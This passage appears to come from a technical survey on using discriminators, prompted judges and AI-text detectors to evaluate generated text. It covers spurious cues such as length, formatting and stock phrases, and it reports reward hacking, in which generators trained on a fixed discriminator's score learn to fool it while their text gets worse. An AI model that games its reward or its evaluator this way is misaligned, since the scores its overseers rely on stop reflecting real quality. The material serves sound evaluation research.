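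By that rough yardstick, 0.679 is close to what real replies would have scored, while the scores around 0.95 are too high to reflect relevance alone and probably reflect a recognisable machine style. The sampled replies were still bad, as reading them shows, but we can't conclude that from the check's numbers alone. Human ratings would have helped, but the crowd workers in the study compared only an adversarially trained chatbot with a re-ranking one, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.372.

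In *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2018) generated Chinese hospital notes with three systems. They published separate results for three controls: real notes against real, generated against generated, and real against random.

| System | AdverSuc | Accuracy, real against random | Average error on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.301 | 66% | 0.140 |
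| SeqGAN (earlier adversarial method) | 0.135 | 89% | 0.052 |
| mtGAN (their method) | 0.304 | 72% | 0.130 |

The two highest AdverSuc scores came from the discriminators that were worst at separating real notes from random ones. Guessing would give an average error of 0.167 on these three controls, and both discriminators had errors closer to that than to zero. Guan and colleagues concede that they can't say what mtGAN would have scored with a more reliable discriminator, so the comparison with SeqGAN is unclear.

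### Prompted and trained judges on the same conversations

A prompted language model can be just as weak a judge. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They generated another 3,549 with three user simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first simulator followed only written instructions. The second also received three similar real conversations at each turn, and they fine-tuned the third on the real conversations.

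They asked a small Gemini model to label each conversation human or simulated. With written instructions alone, it was right 57% of the time. Since 54% of the collection was human, answering "human" every time would have been nearly as accurate. They then fine-tuned the same model on labelled conversations. Its accuracy rose rapidly with the number of examples and reached 99% with the full training set of about 6,150 conversations. Under the instructions-only model, the simulators had an AdverSuc of 0.43, better than that of the incoherent sampled replies of 2017. Under the fully fine-tuned model, their AdverSuc was 0.01.

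The prompted judge's instructions described at length how people make typing errors, use slang such as "idk" and wander off the subject, while simulated users write flawlessly and stick to the task. But the shopper in the paper's sample conversation writes full, punctuated sentences and talks only about sneakers, so a judge that followed the instructions might well call that person simulated. This is only a guess at the cause of the judge's mistakes, because the paper doesn't analyse them. A simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, which suggests that surface cues were enough to tell most conversations apart.

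Newer prompted judges can do much better than 57%, though not reliably. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from an experiment in which people questioned a human and a machine side by side. The judge had to pick the transcript with the human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, GPT-5.5 76%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40%. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 89% of the time.

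These averages hide large differences between generators. Opus was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona, but only 59% when a prompt told the machine to act as an introverted, nerdy student. GPTZero's accuracy held up against the persona but fell to 59% against ELIZA, a 1960s pattern-matching chatbot that Opus and GPT-5.5 identified every time. A judge that does well on one generator may therefore be close to guessing on another.

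The choice of judge can change whether generated text beats human text. In *MirrorBench* (2026), by Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o played the user, and several models judged its messages against a real user's. GPT-4o and GPT-5 preferred the simulated user, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did not. The paper suggests that judges may favour models from their own family.

Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges and two controls, one that compares a human conversation with itself and one that compares a simulated conversation with itself. In pairwise comparisons, the ideal win rate for both controls is 0.5. A judge that guesses also gets 0.5, so these controls have the same limitation as the first two tasks of 2017. The formula for adjusting scores compounds this problem because it divides by the difference between the two control results. If both are exactly 0.5,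 any simulator with a win rate slightly above 0.5 gets the maximum adjusted score of 1, and any simulator slightly below gets 0.

### Checks to run before trusting a score near 50%

An evaluator can begin by plotting a learning curve, training the same discriminator on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 texts and measuring its accuracy on the same test set each time. If the results are 54%, 58%, 63% and 67%, accuracy is still climbing, so more training data would probably make the generator look worse. If they are 64%, 66%, 67% and 67%, more data of the same kind won't change much. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *iTAG*, checked learning curves this way when testing whether detectors could recognise their generated medical, business and legal texts.

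Comparing generators also requires training their discriminators equally. Otherwise the generator whose discriminator was trained on the fewest examples gets an unfair advantage. *DIAL* avoids this by training every simulator's discriminator on the same number of sessions with the same settings.

A flat learning curve can also mean that the discriminator is the wrong type. Hager and colleagues trained two classifiers on their transcripts to look for superficial patterns. One used word frequencies and was right 47% of the time, no better than chance. The other, a small language model called DistilBERT, was right 78% of the time. An evaluator who tried only the first might have concluded that the machines were indistinguishable from people. On the shopping conversations, though, word counts were nearly enough to tell the two apart.

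It makes sense to try several types of discriminator, since nobody can know in advance which will work. Wang and colleagues used four, ranging from fastText, which averages word representations, to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The highest accuracy is again the most informative, but the evaluator should choose the best type on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another, so that luck doesn't inflate the result.

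Evaluators can test which faults a discriminator detects by planting flawed texts among those it scores. For example, they might swap replies between real conversations and have the discriminator score the damaged conversations along with the generator's output. If it labels most of the damaged conversations as human, a good score for the generator is no evidence that its output is coherent.

Hathidara and colleagues did something similar by withholding information from their simulators, which normally receive a description of what the real user wanted. Without any description, GPT-4o had a win rate of zero against real users on ClariQ, a collection of conversations with clarifying questions, so the judge could evidently detect a completely generic user. But when GPT-4o received only a short topic phrase, its win rate rose from 0.42 with the full description to 0.59, even though a separate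 measure of similarity to the real user fell slightly. In one failure from another collection, the real user posed a logic puzzle about whether Joe is faster than Mark, while the simulated user asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah is faster. A person might well ask that, but it wasn't what this user wanted to know. The planted faults should therefore include the ones that matter for the generator's purpose.

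They should also include plain nonsense. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text from one model with 37 different settings, some of which made the word choice so random that the output made no sense. Two ready-made detectors, which treat surprising wording as a sign of a human author, tended to rate this nonsense as more human than real human text. These modern detectors have the same sampling problem seen in 2017. A classifier trained on text from all the settings was right at least 95% of the time for each setting.

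Prompted judges also need tests with known answers. Gul and colleagues wrote ten versions of a prompt with worked examples and kept the one that most often picked the real conversation, which it did 71% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because choosing the best of ten favors prompts that scored well partly by luck. A weak judge does more harm when developers use its verdicts as a training reward. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* uses a judge's verdicts this way, but it evaluates the results with a different and possibly stronger judge.

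The remaining check is to score human texts as if a generator had written them. A discriminator trained to separate two random halves of the human texts should get about 50% accuracy on fresh ones. The finished discriminator should accept new human texts about as often as it accepted those in the original test set. If it accepts them less often, it may have learned to recognise one source of human writing. When Dubois and colleagues replaced their human test texts with news articles from another collection, their classifier's average accuracy fell to 72%, although the training data had included some news.

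Comparing human texts with each other also shows how large a difference has to be to exceed the ordinary variation between groups of people. Meshi and colleagues drew two separate groups of 300 human conversations and compared the number of words the users wrote. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.045 between the two human groups. Between humans and the simulators it was far larger, at 0.461 for the simulator with instructions only, 0.419 for the one with examples and 0.230 for the fine-tuned one.

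A discriminator can recognize human texts and still be useless for evaluating a particular generator. Meshi and colleagues trained one discriminator on real conversations and those of the instructions-only simulator, and it separated the two perfectly. When they tested it on the fine-tuned simulator, it still accepted 98.8% of the human conversations, but it also labelled about 96% of the simulated ones human, and its overall accuracy was 47.6%. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator's own conversations identified all of them, so the first discriminator's low accuracy did not mean that the simulator imitated shoppers almost perfectly.

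## Length, style and data artefacts that discriminators rely on

A discriminator's high accuracy can also mislead, because training rewards any feature that separates the human texts from the machine texts, and the two collections can differ in many ways besides quality.

### The Smart Reply experiment

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, found this problem in one of the earliest tests of a discriminator on dialogue. Their generator was a model of the kind behind Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to incoming messages in Google's Inbox email app. Human evaluation was difficult because engineers could not read the private emails.

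They kept the generator fixed and used emails held out from its training. They left the real reply in half of the email-reply pairs and replaced it with a reply sampled from the generator in the other half. A second recurrent network read the email and the reply and learned to predict whether the reply was real or generated. It was right 62.5% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.25, sampling error aside.

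To see what the discriminator had learned, they sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score and by the generator's probability. The discriminator's score rose strongly with length, and long replies scored well even when they were incoherent. Among replies of the same length, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.02, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The discriminator also gave higher scores to rarer wording. For an email asking whether someone was going to a party, its top one-word replies were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah", while the generator's were "Yes", "No" and "yes".

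Both tendencies correspond to known faults in such generators, which write too many short replies and too many stock phrases. If the generator rarely writes long replies, a long reply is more likely to be human. A perfect discriminator would still reject a long reply that was incoherent, because people rarely write such replies. A discriminator that has mostly learned about length will accept it, because it judges each reply by a pattern in the generator's replies as a whole, which may not hold for that reply.

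Kannan and Vinyals said they had no evidence that a generator would do better with human judges if it fooled the discriminator more often. They also noticed that discriminators had more difficulty detecting sampled replies than replies from beam search, although people tend to prefer replies generated with some search. Li and colleagues then ran into the same conflict when their sampled replies were incoherent.

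### Crude features that match learned scores

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) looked for the same weakness in a wider group of automatic metrics that score summaries or replies without a reference text. One of them, MAUDE, is close to a discriminator because its developers trained it to separate real replies from corrupted ones.

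A spurious correlate is a feature that tracks human ratings in the data at hand but not in a carefully constructed test set. For example, if a collection contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will appear to measure conversation quality very well.

For dialogue, they tested two such features: the length of a reply and its perplexity, a measure of how surprising its words are to a language model. Neither takes account of the message being answered. Yet on one collection of conversations, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the three learned judges did, and on another it did about as well as the best of them. On that second collection, MAUDE's scores correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.37) than with human ratings (0.30).

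Durmus and colleagues tested whether a crude feature could predict which of two systems wrote news summaries more faithful to the article. The feature was density, the average length of the passages a summary copies. Across all pairs of 16 systems, density picked the more faithful one 81% of the time, and two learned judges did so 80% and 79% of the time. Among the best systems, which were faithful without copying much and differed little in density, all three were right only 38% to 40% of the time, worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues then trained a judge whose internal representation carried as little information about density as possible. It was right 85% of the time overall and 59% of the time among the best systems.

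### Formatting and stock phrases

Some cues come from how researchers assembled the data rather than from the generator. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten scientific text datasets used to train and test detectors. They gave a simple classifier 27 surface features, such as average word length and comma rate, but no information about which words occurred. It scored between 0.83 and 0.997 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is usually close to accuracy when they are the same size.

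In three collections of arXiv abstracts, most of this success came from formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the models usually produced unbroken blocks of text. In two of the three collections, every human abstract contained a double space but only about 2% of the machine ones did, so a search for double spaces could tell them apart almost perfectly. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes, the simple classifier's scores on these three collections fell from 0.95 or more to about 0.75 or less, while its scores on the other seven hardly changed.

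A baseline like this shows that the cue is in the data, but not that a particular discriminator uses it. To test that, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave the machine abstracts human-style line breaks without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the machine style. Compared with the control, the human-style formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, although that detector had caught fewer than half of the machine abstracts. The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed.

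A discriminator's scores also depend on the language model it is built on. RoBERTa receives line breaks as part of its input, but the version of DeBERTa in the study discards them. On the same three collections, RoBERTa scored above 0.99 and DeBERTa between 0.69 and 0.77, so discriminators built on them could rate the same generator very differently. RoBERTa's advantage did not hold on four collections without the formatting difference, where it scored 0.333, the result of giving every text the same label. When the researchers standardised the formatting before training, that score rose to 0.652.

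Discriminators can also rely on stock phrases. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a popular collection for testing detectors, and found that nearly 95% of its texts from a Claude model began with a phrase such as "Here is". When they put a sentence of this kind in front of 560 human texts, a discriminator trained on the original data labelled 492 of them machine-written, while one trained on cleaned data mislabelled only 16.

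However, cleaning made little difference to accuracy on other kinds of text, which stayed between 78% and 81%. The discriminator used the stock phrase when it was there but had learned other cues too. An evaluator therefore needs both to add a cue, to see whether the discriminator responds to it, and to remove the cue and retrain, to see how much of the accuracy depends on it.

### Length, truncation and topic

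Machine texts often differ in length from human ones because the prompt asked for a certain number of words or because the generator hit a limit and stopped mid-sentence. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes the common remedy of telling the model roughly how many words to write and then trimming both texts in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This equalises length but can introduce a new cue. The shorter text keeps its natural ending while the longer one breaks off, so if the machine texts are usually longer, a discriminator can identify them by their broken endings. Cutting a few more words from both texts avoids this.

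Trimming only the machine texts can make a discriminator look better than it is. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) cut both human and machine texts to the same lengths. With its threshold fixed, RADAR caught 24% of the full-length machine texts and 74% of those cut to 50 words, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts cut to 50 words.

Detectors are less reliable on short texts, even when the human and generated texts are the same length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that many detectors add up evidence word by word, so short texts provide less of it, and that the scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter. A threshold chosen on long texts can then produce far more false alarms on short ones. The paper proposes that a detector return "not enough text" below a certain length.

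Human and generated texts may differ in topic even when their prompts match. An evaluator can check for this by training a classifier on nouns and names alone. If the classifier separates the two collections well, they probably still differ in topic.

### Who wrote the reference texts, and when

A discriminator may also learn to recognise a group of human writers, such as people writing in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that tested seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays machine-written, but the detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers' writing.

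Later evidence is mixed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. For autistic writers, the paper found only anecdotal evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes the dataset of Liang and colleagues as small and cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

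Comparisons between groups of writers are hard to interpret because the groups may also write about different subjects. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing 135,389 texts by non-native writers with professionally edited versions of the same texts. On the originals from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, the false-alarm rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes are partly due to rescaling every detector's scores and applying one threshold to all of them.

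Editing lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and content of each text stayed the same, so the detectors must have been responding to the polish of the English, in opposite directions. The study did not include edited machine texts, though, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data.

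The choice of reference writers affects a generator's score. If the generator simulates language learners and the references come from native speakers, the discriminator will penalise it for the simple language it should produce. The reference sample also has to be broad. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) finds that human texts vary more than machine texts, so a classifier trained on a narrow sample of human writing generalises poorly. It helps to report the false-alarm rate separately for each group of human writers.

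The date of the reference texts matters because recent ones may contain machine-generated text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody knows how many of the recent flags are false alarms. Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite an estimate that authors used a language model to help write 13.5% of biomedical papers in 2024.

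Machine text among the references makes a generator look better than it is. If a share ε of the reference texts actually comes from the generator under evaluation, the measurable distance shrinks in proportion:

measured TV = (1 − ε) × true TV

If the true distance is 1, a perfect discriminator never makes a mistake. When a third of the references are contaminated, the distance falls to 0.67 and the best possible accuracy falls to 83%. Shill and Nandi found contamination of this size in two ready-made parts of DetectRL, where a third of the human class was mislabelled. If the contaminating text comes from other models, the size of the effect depends on how much those models resemble the generator.

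Using only old references solves this problem but creates another, because a discriminator can recognise the period from names, events and vocabulary. A simple check is to train a classifier to separate old human texts from recent ones reliably known to be human. If it succeeds, the discriminator could be using the date to tell human text from generated text.

### Why accuracy falls on new text

Reliance on such cues helps explain why a discriminator can be nearly perfect on one collection of texts and poor on the next. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of machine texts a classifier finds with the share of its "machine" labels that are right. One classifier scored 0.97 on texts from the collection used to train it, where the human texts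 were largely fiction, and 0.67 on a collection of more ordinary prose.

They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision, to examine the classifiers. For a classifier trained on the ordinary prose, the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it labelled correctly and the human texts it mislabelled both had a median of one. By the published counts, it mislabelled 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Its F1 was still about 0.81 because most of the test texts were machine-written and it labelled nearly all of those correctly. Labelling every text as machine-written would have given an F1 of 0.77.

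Ranking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by how often they fool a classifier would give opposite results depending on the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on the first collection missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's, while one trained on the second missed 3% and 18%. Some cues do seem to carry over between collections, since combining four classifiers trained on the first raised the average F1 on a third collection from 0.64 to 0.95.

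Careful cleaning of the data does not remove the problem. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, matched every machine text to a human one on the same topic, told the generators how long to write, and removed stock openings, headings and bullet points. Their discriminators were almost perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but those trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news.

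Xia and colleagues compared these drops with changes in 80 linguistic features. When the test texts came from a new generator, the strongest overall correlation was 0.42, for the use of past tenses. When they came from a new genre, no feature remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. How machine writing differs from human writing probably depends on the genre. An evaluator therefore needs a discriminator trained on the kind of text being evaluated, and can't assume that the cues found in one study will apply in another.

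### A worked example: length behind an accuracy of 80%

Suppose a discriminator correctly labels 1,600 of 2,000 chat replies, half of them human-written and half machine-written, for an accuracy of 80%. The evaluator suspects that it relies on length, and trains a second classifier whose only input is the number of words. This classifier learns to label replies under 20 words as human and the rest as machine-written. The table gives invented results for the original discriminator in each length group.

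| Group | Replies | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, human | 780 | 741 | 95% |
| Short, machine | 260 | 78 | 30% |
| Long, human | 220 | 55 | 25% |
| Long, machine | 740 | 726 | 98% |

The length rule correctly classifies the short human replies and the long machine replies, which make up 1,520 of the 2,000 replies, or 76%. Length alone can therefore account for 26 of the discriminator's 30 percentage points above chance.

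The table also shows that the discriminator relies on length or on something closely tied to it. On short machine replies and long human ones, where judging by length gives the wrong answer, the discriminator is right only 133 times out of 480, or 28%.

Next, the evaluator equalises length by keeping 260 human and 260 machine replies from the short group and 220 of each from the long group. The length rule now scores exactly 50%. If the discriminator's accuracy within each group stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to about 62%. A new discriminator trained on length-matched replies might do better, because it would have to learn other cues. The evaluator should train one before concluding that 62% is the best accuracy possible without length. Real tests also need narrower bands than "short" and "long", since length can still differ within each.

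Matching gives extra weight to unusually long human replies and unusually short machine replies, so the 62% doesn't describe how the generator normally writes.

### When the cue is a real defect

Length should sometimes count, since a simulated user ought to be as brief as a real one. Voznyuk and Grabovoy distinguish between formatting left over from data collection and genuine differences in style. In some of their collections, human and machine abstracts had nearly identical formatting but still differed in average word length, a difference that cleaning up the formatting could not remove.

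Whether a cue should count against the generator usually depends on where the cue came from. If line breaks vanished when someone saved the output, the data is at fault, and the evaluator should fix it and retrain the discriminator. If the generator itself produced the difference, the answer depends on the text's intended use. Smart Reply's suggestions were shorter than people's own emails, but a suggestion that someone selects with a tap may well need to be short. In the worked example, the 80% figure is the relevant one for a user simulator. For a tool that drafts replies, the 62% figure is more informative about the writing, because an instruction could correct the length.

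Even when length is a real defect, a discriminator measures it only indirectly. Comparing word counts directly, as Meshi and colleagues did, also shows how large the difference is. An evaluator can report that comparison separately and use the length-matched discriminator to look for differences that nobody has thought to count.

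## What happens when text is trained to pass the discriminator

Developers can use a discriminator's score to improve a generator as well as to evaluate it. They can train the generator to raise the score, or produce many outputs or versions of the generator and keep the one that scores best. Both methods raise the score, but some of the increase may come from the discriminator's mistakes rather than better text. Raising a score used in training without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

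### How a score can rise while the text gets worse

Training on a score is a form of reinforcement learning. The generator writes several responses to the same prompt, and the discriminator scores them. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over thousands of prompts. A high-scoring response is reinforced in the same way whether it was humanlike or the discriminator was wrong about it.

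Training text to pass a discriminator can go wrong even when the discriminator is well made. Suppose people write a long message 10% of the time and a chatbot does so 2% of the time, and the discriminator's only input is whether a message is long or short. By the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, a long message comes from a person with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, and a short one with probability 48%. The best rule is therefore to label long messages human and short ones machine-written.

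Now the chatbot trains with the label "human" as its reward. Only long messages earn anything, so it learns to write nothing else.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's messages that are long | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the chatbot's messages that are long | 2% | 100% |
| Fooling rate with the original discriminator | 2% | 100% |
| Total variation distance in length | 0.08 | 0.90 |
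| Best accuracy of a new discriminator that sees only length | 54% | 95% |

The chatbot now gets a perfect score from the original discriminator, but it has become much easier to tell from a person. The discriminator's rule was the best possible one for the original chatbot, but training changed the chatbot. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this distribution shift, meaning that the generator moves away from the texts on which the evaluator is reliable.

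Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, observed almost the same thing in a real model. They trained a small language model to imitate a set of reference answers to questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers, so the discriminator separated one model's text from another's. It used eight measurements of each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five proportions describing the answer's topic, and its length.

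When the model was trained against a fixed discriminator, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word pieces), while the reference answers averaged 532. The AUROC fell to 0.076, far below the ideal of 0.5, which means the discriminator nearly always ranked the model's answers above the references. Quality also fell. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the model's answers over those of the original, untuned model in 79.0% of comparisons before this training and 58.1% after it, excluding ties.

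When Wiliński and colleagues instead refitted the discriminator regularly on the model's recent answers, the average length ended near 648 tokens, the AUROC was about 0.54 and the win rate was 85.8%. Removing length from the eight measurements worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the fixed discriminator and 84.6% for the refitted one. This fix was possible because they could inspect how much weight each measurement carried, but a neural network that reads the raw text has no such list of measurements to inspect.

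### Rising scores and independent measures of quality

Reward hacking is easy to recognise in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. *Cooper* (2025) trained a language model on the scores of a fixed reward model, which grades answers. The training reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. When *Cooper* updated the reward model during training, the reward stayed lower, around 0.5, but accuracy ended higher, at 58%.

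For conversation, the independent measure has to come from people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A prompted judge scored each prediction on how closely it matched the real reply's meaning and how much of the reply's information it included. The score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

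Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which. Replies from the untrained model won 36.5% of the time. Replies from the two models trained on the judge's score never won. They had become long-winded and over-polite, with repeated affirmations and needless questions. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. Ordinary fine-tuning on real replies, without the judge, raised the win rate to 47.25%.

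Some of these faults can't be seen in a single text. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write counselling replies and another to write short stories, using reward models that predict which of two texts people would prefer. Both reward scores rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

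Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which a reply with one of the discovered faults lost to a reply without any, added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, retrained the reward model and started again. Reward hacking occurred again, mostly through different faults. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the usual test of a reward model did not reveal the problem.

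Weak spots of this kind seem to be common. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for texts that 12 automatic evaluators would badly misjudge. Across four dialogue datasets, they found a poor reply with a high score in 90% to 94% of cases on average, and a good reply with a low score in 79% to 92%. A language model decided which replies were good, though Chen and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. The evaluators graded quality and did not separate human from machine text, but a generator trained against a discriminator searches in a similar way, with thousands of attempts. Some developers build systems to get machine text past detectors, so they look for weak spots in a widely used detector even when no evaluator trains against it.

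### Selecting by the score

Training usually produces many saved versions of the generator, called checkpoints. A developer who never trains on the discriminator's score can still exploit the discriminator's errors by keeping the checkpoint with the highest fooling rate.

Suppose each checkpoint's score is its true quality plus the discriminator's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The top scorer among 10 checkpoints will be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.4 points, above the average. On average, only half of that lead comes from better text, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores.

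Selection is weaker than training for two reasons. The best candidate's expected lead over the average grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.54 standard deviations for 10 to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Selection is also limited to texts the generator already produces, whereas training builds each change on the last and can reach texts the original generator would almost never have written.

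The discriminator's error has two parts. One is luck in the sample of texts, which testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh texts removes. The other is a consistent mistake, such as scoring long messages too highly. Fresh texts don't remove this error, because the same discriminator will make the same mistake on them.

Selecting answers with a discriminator can bring a modest gain. Wiliński and colleagues used one to choose the best of 16 answers to each question. It separated the model's answers from the references well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for answers meant for adults and 0.91 for those meant for children. Yet a separate judge preferred its choice to a randomly chosen answer in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. They suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much. Telling two sources apart is also a different task from ranking answers from one source.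 In another comparison, they chose checkpoints using the same judge and prompts that produced the reported win rates, and they warn that those win rates may be too high.

### The UserLM-2.0 experiments

The most detailed test of a discriminator as a training reward is the work of Gul and colleagues on UserLM-2.0, the user simulator whose three very different naturalness scores appeared earlier. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on the users' side of real chatbot conversations, then trained it by reinforcement learning for 156 steps. In each step, the model played the user in 512 conversations with an assistant, eight for each of 64 tasks, or about 80,000 conversations in total across all steps.

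The reward had several parts:

- Naturalness was worth 1 point if the discriminator gave the conversation a probability above 0.5 of being real, and nothing otherwise.
- Coverage was worth up to 1 point, according to how many of the task's sub-goals the simulated user mentioned.
- Ending the conversation after mentioning every sub-goal earned 0.2 points, and ending it too early cost 0.2.
- The whole reward was zero if the simulator copied out its instructions, repeated an earlier message or began writing the assistant's part.

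The discriminator had 395 million parameters, about a twentieth of the simulator's size, and took the task description and the user's messages as input. Gul and colleagues retrained it every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of these conversations came from tasks in the latest 25 steps and half from tasks in earlier steps, so that the discriminator would learn the simulator's new patterns without forgetting the old ones.

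They retrained the discriminator because, in early experiments where it was trained only once, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages.

They compared several versions on 2,000 new tasks with the three judges described earlier (specific, pooled and Pangram), none of which was used in training. The table gives each judge's average score out of 100, where higher means more human. A conversation passes if at least one judge gives it 50 or more. It is valid if it also covers at least 80% of the sub-goals, ends properly and avoids the three faults that would cancel the reward.

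| Version | Specific | Pooled | Pangram | Pass | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting point | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Prompted judge, choice between two | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
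| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Retrained, no coverage or ending reward | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% | 19.0% |
| Retrained, no ending reward | 1.8 | 8.5 | 68.7 | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% | 80.2% |

Training the simulator against a fixed discriminator produced worse results than training it with no naturalness reward. The resulting simulator passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the one trained without the reward, and it scored lower with every judge. GPT-5.6-Sol, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, passed 10.2% of the time. Gul and colleagues read the conversations and found that the simulator had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably got past the fixed discriminator.

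Training with the prompted judges also worked worse than training with no naturalness reward. The judges were inaccurate from the start. The one that chose between two conversations was the judge described earlier, with 71% accuracy, and the one that gave ratings was off by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Simulators trained with these judges ended up averaging as many as 400 words per message.

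The simulator did better on all three judges with the retrained discriminator than without a naturalness reward. To find out why, Gul and colleagues scored the simulator's conversations from each stage of training with the discriminators from every stage. Each discriminator mostly gave high scores to conversations from later stages and low scores to those from earlier ones. The simulator learned to pass each discriminator in turn and kept passing the older ones, but each newly trained discriminator could detect it again. The first discriminator alone would have given a high score to a simulator that newer discriminators easily detected.

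The run without rewards for coverage or ending shows how much the simulator's behavior depends on the information given to the discriminator. The simulator still mentioned 89.8% of the sub-goals. The discriminator had access to the task description, and real users always pursue their own tasks, so a conversation that strayed from the task would probably have looked simulated. But the simulator ended only 30.3% of its conversations properly, which is the main reason so few were valid.

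### Reading the three judges separately

Gul and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the simulator better at its tasks without sacrificing naturalness, and the pass rate did rise from 68.2% to 71.8%. But between the fine-tuned starting point and the final model, the specific discriminator's score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the pooled discriminator's from 50.7 to 36.1. Only Pangram's rose, from 50.7 to 59.2. The pass rate could still rise because a conversation passes if it fools any one judge.

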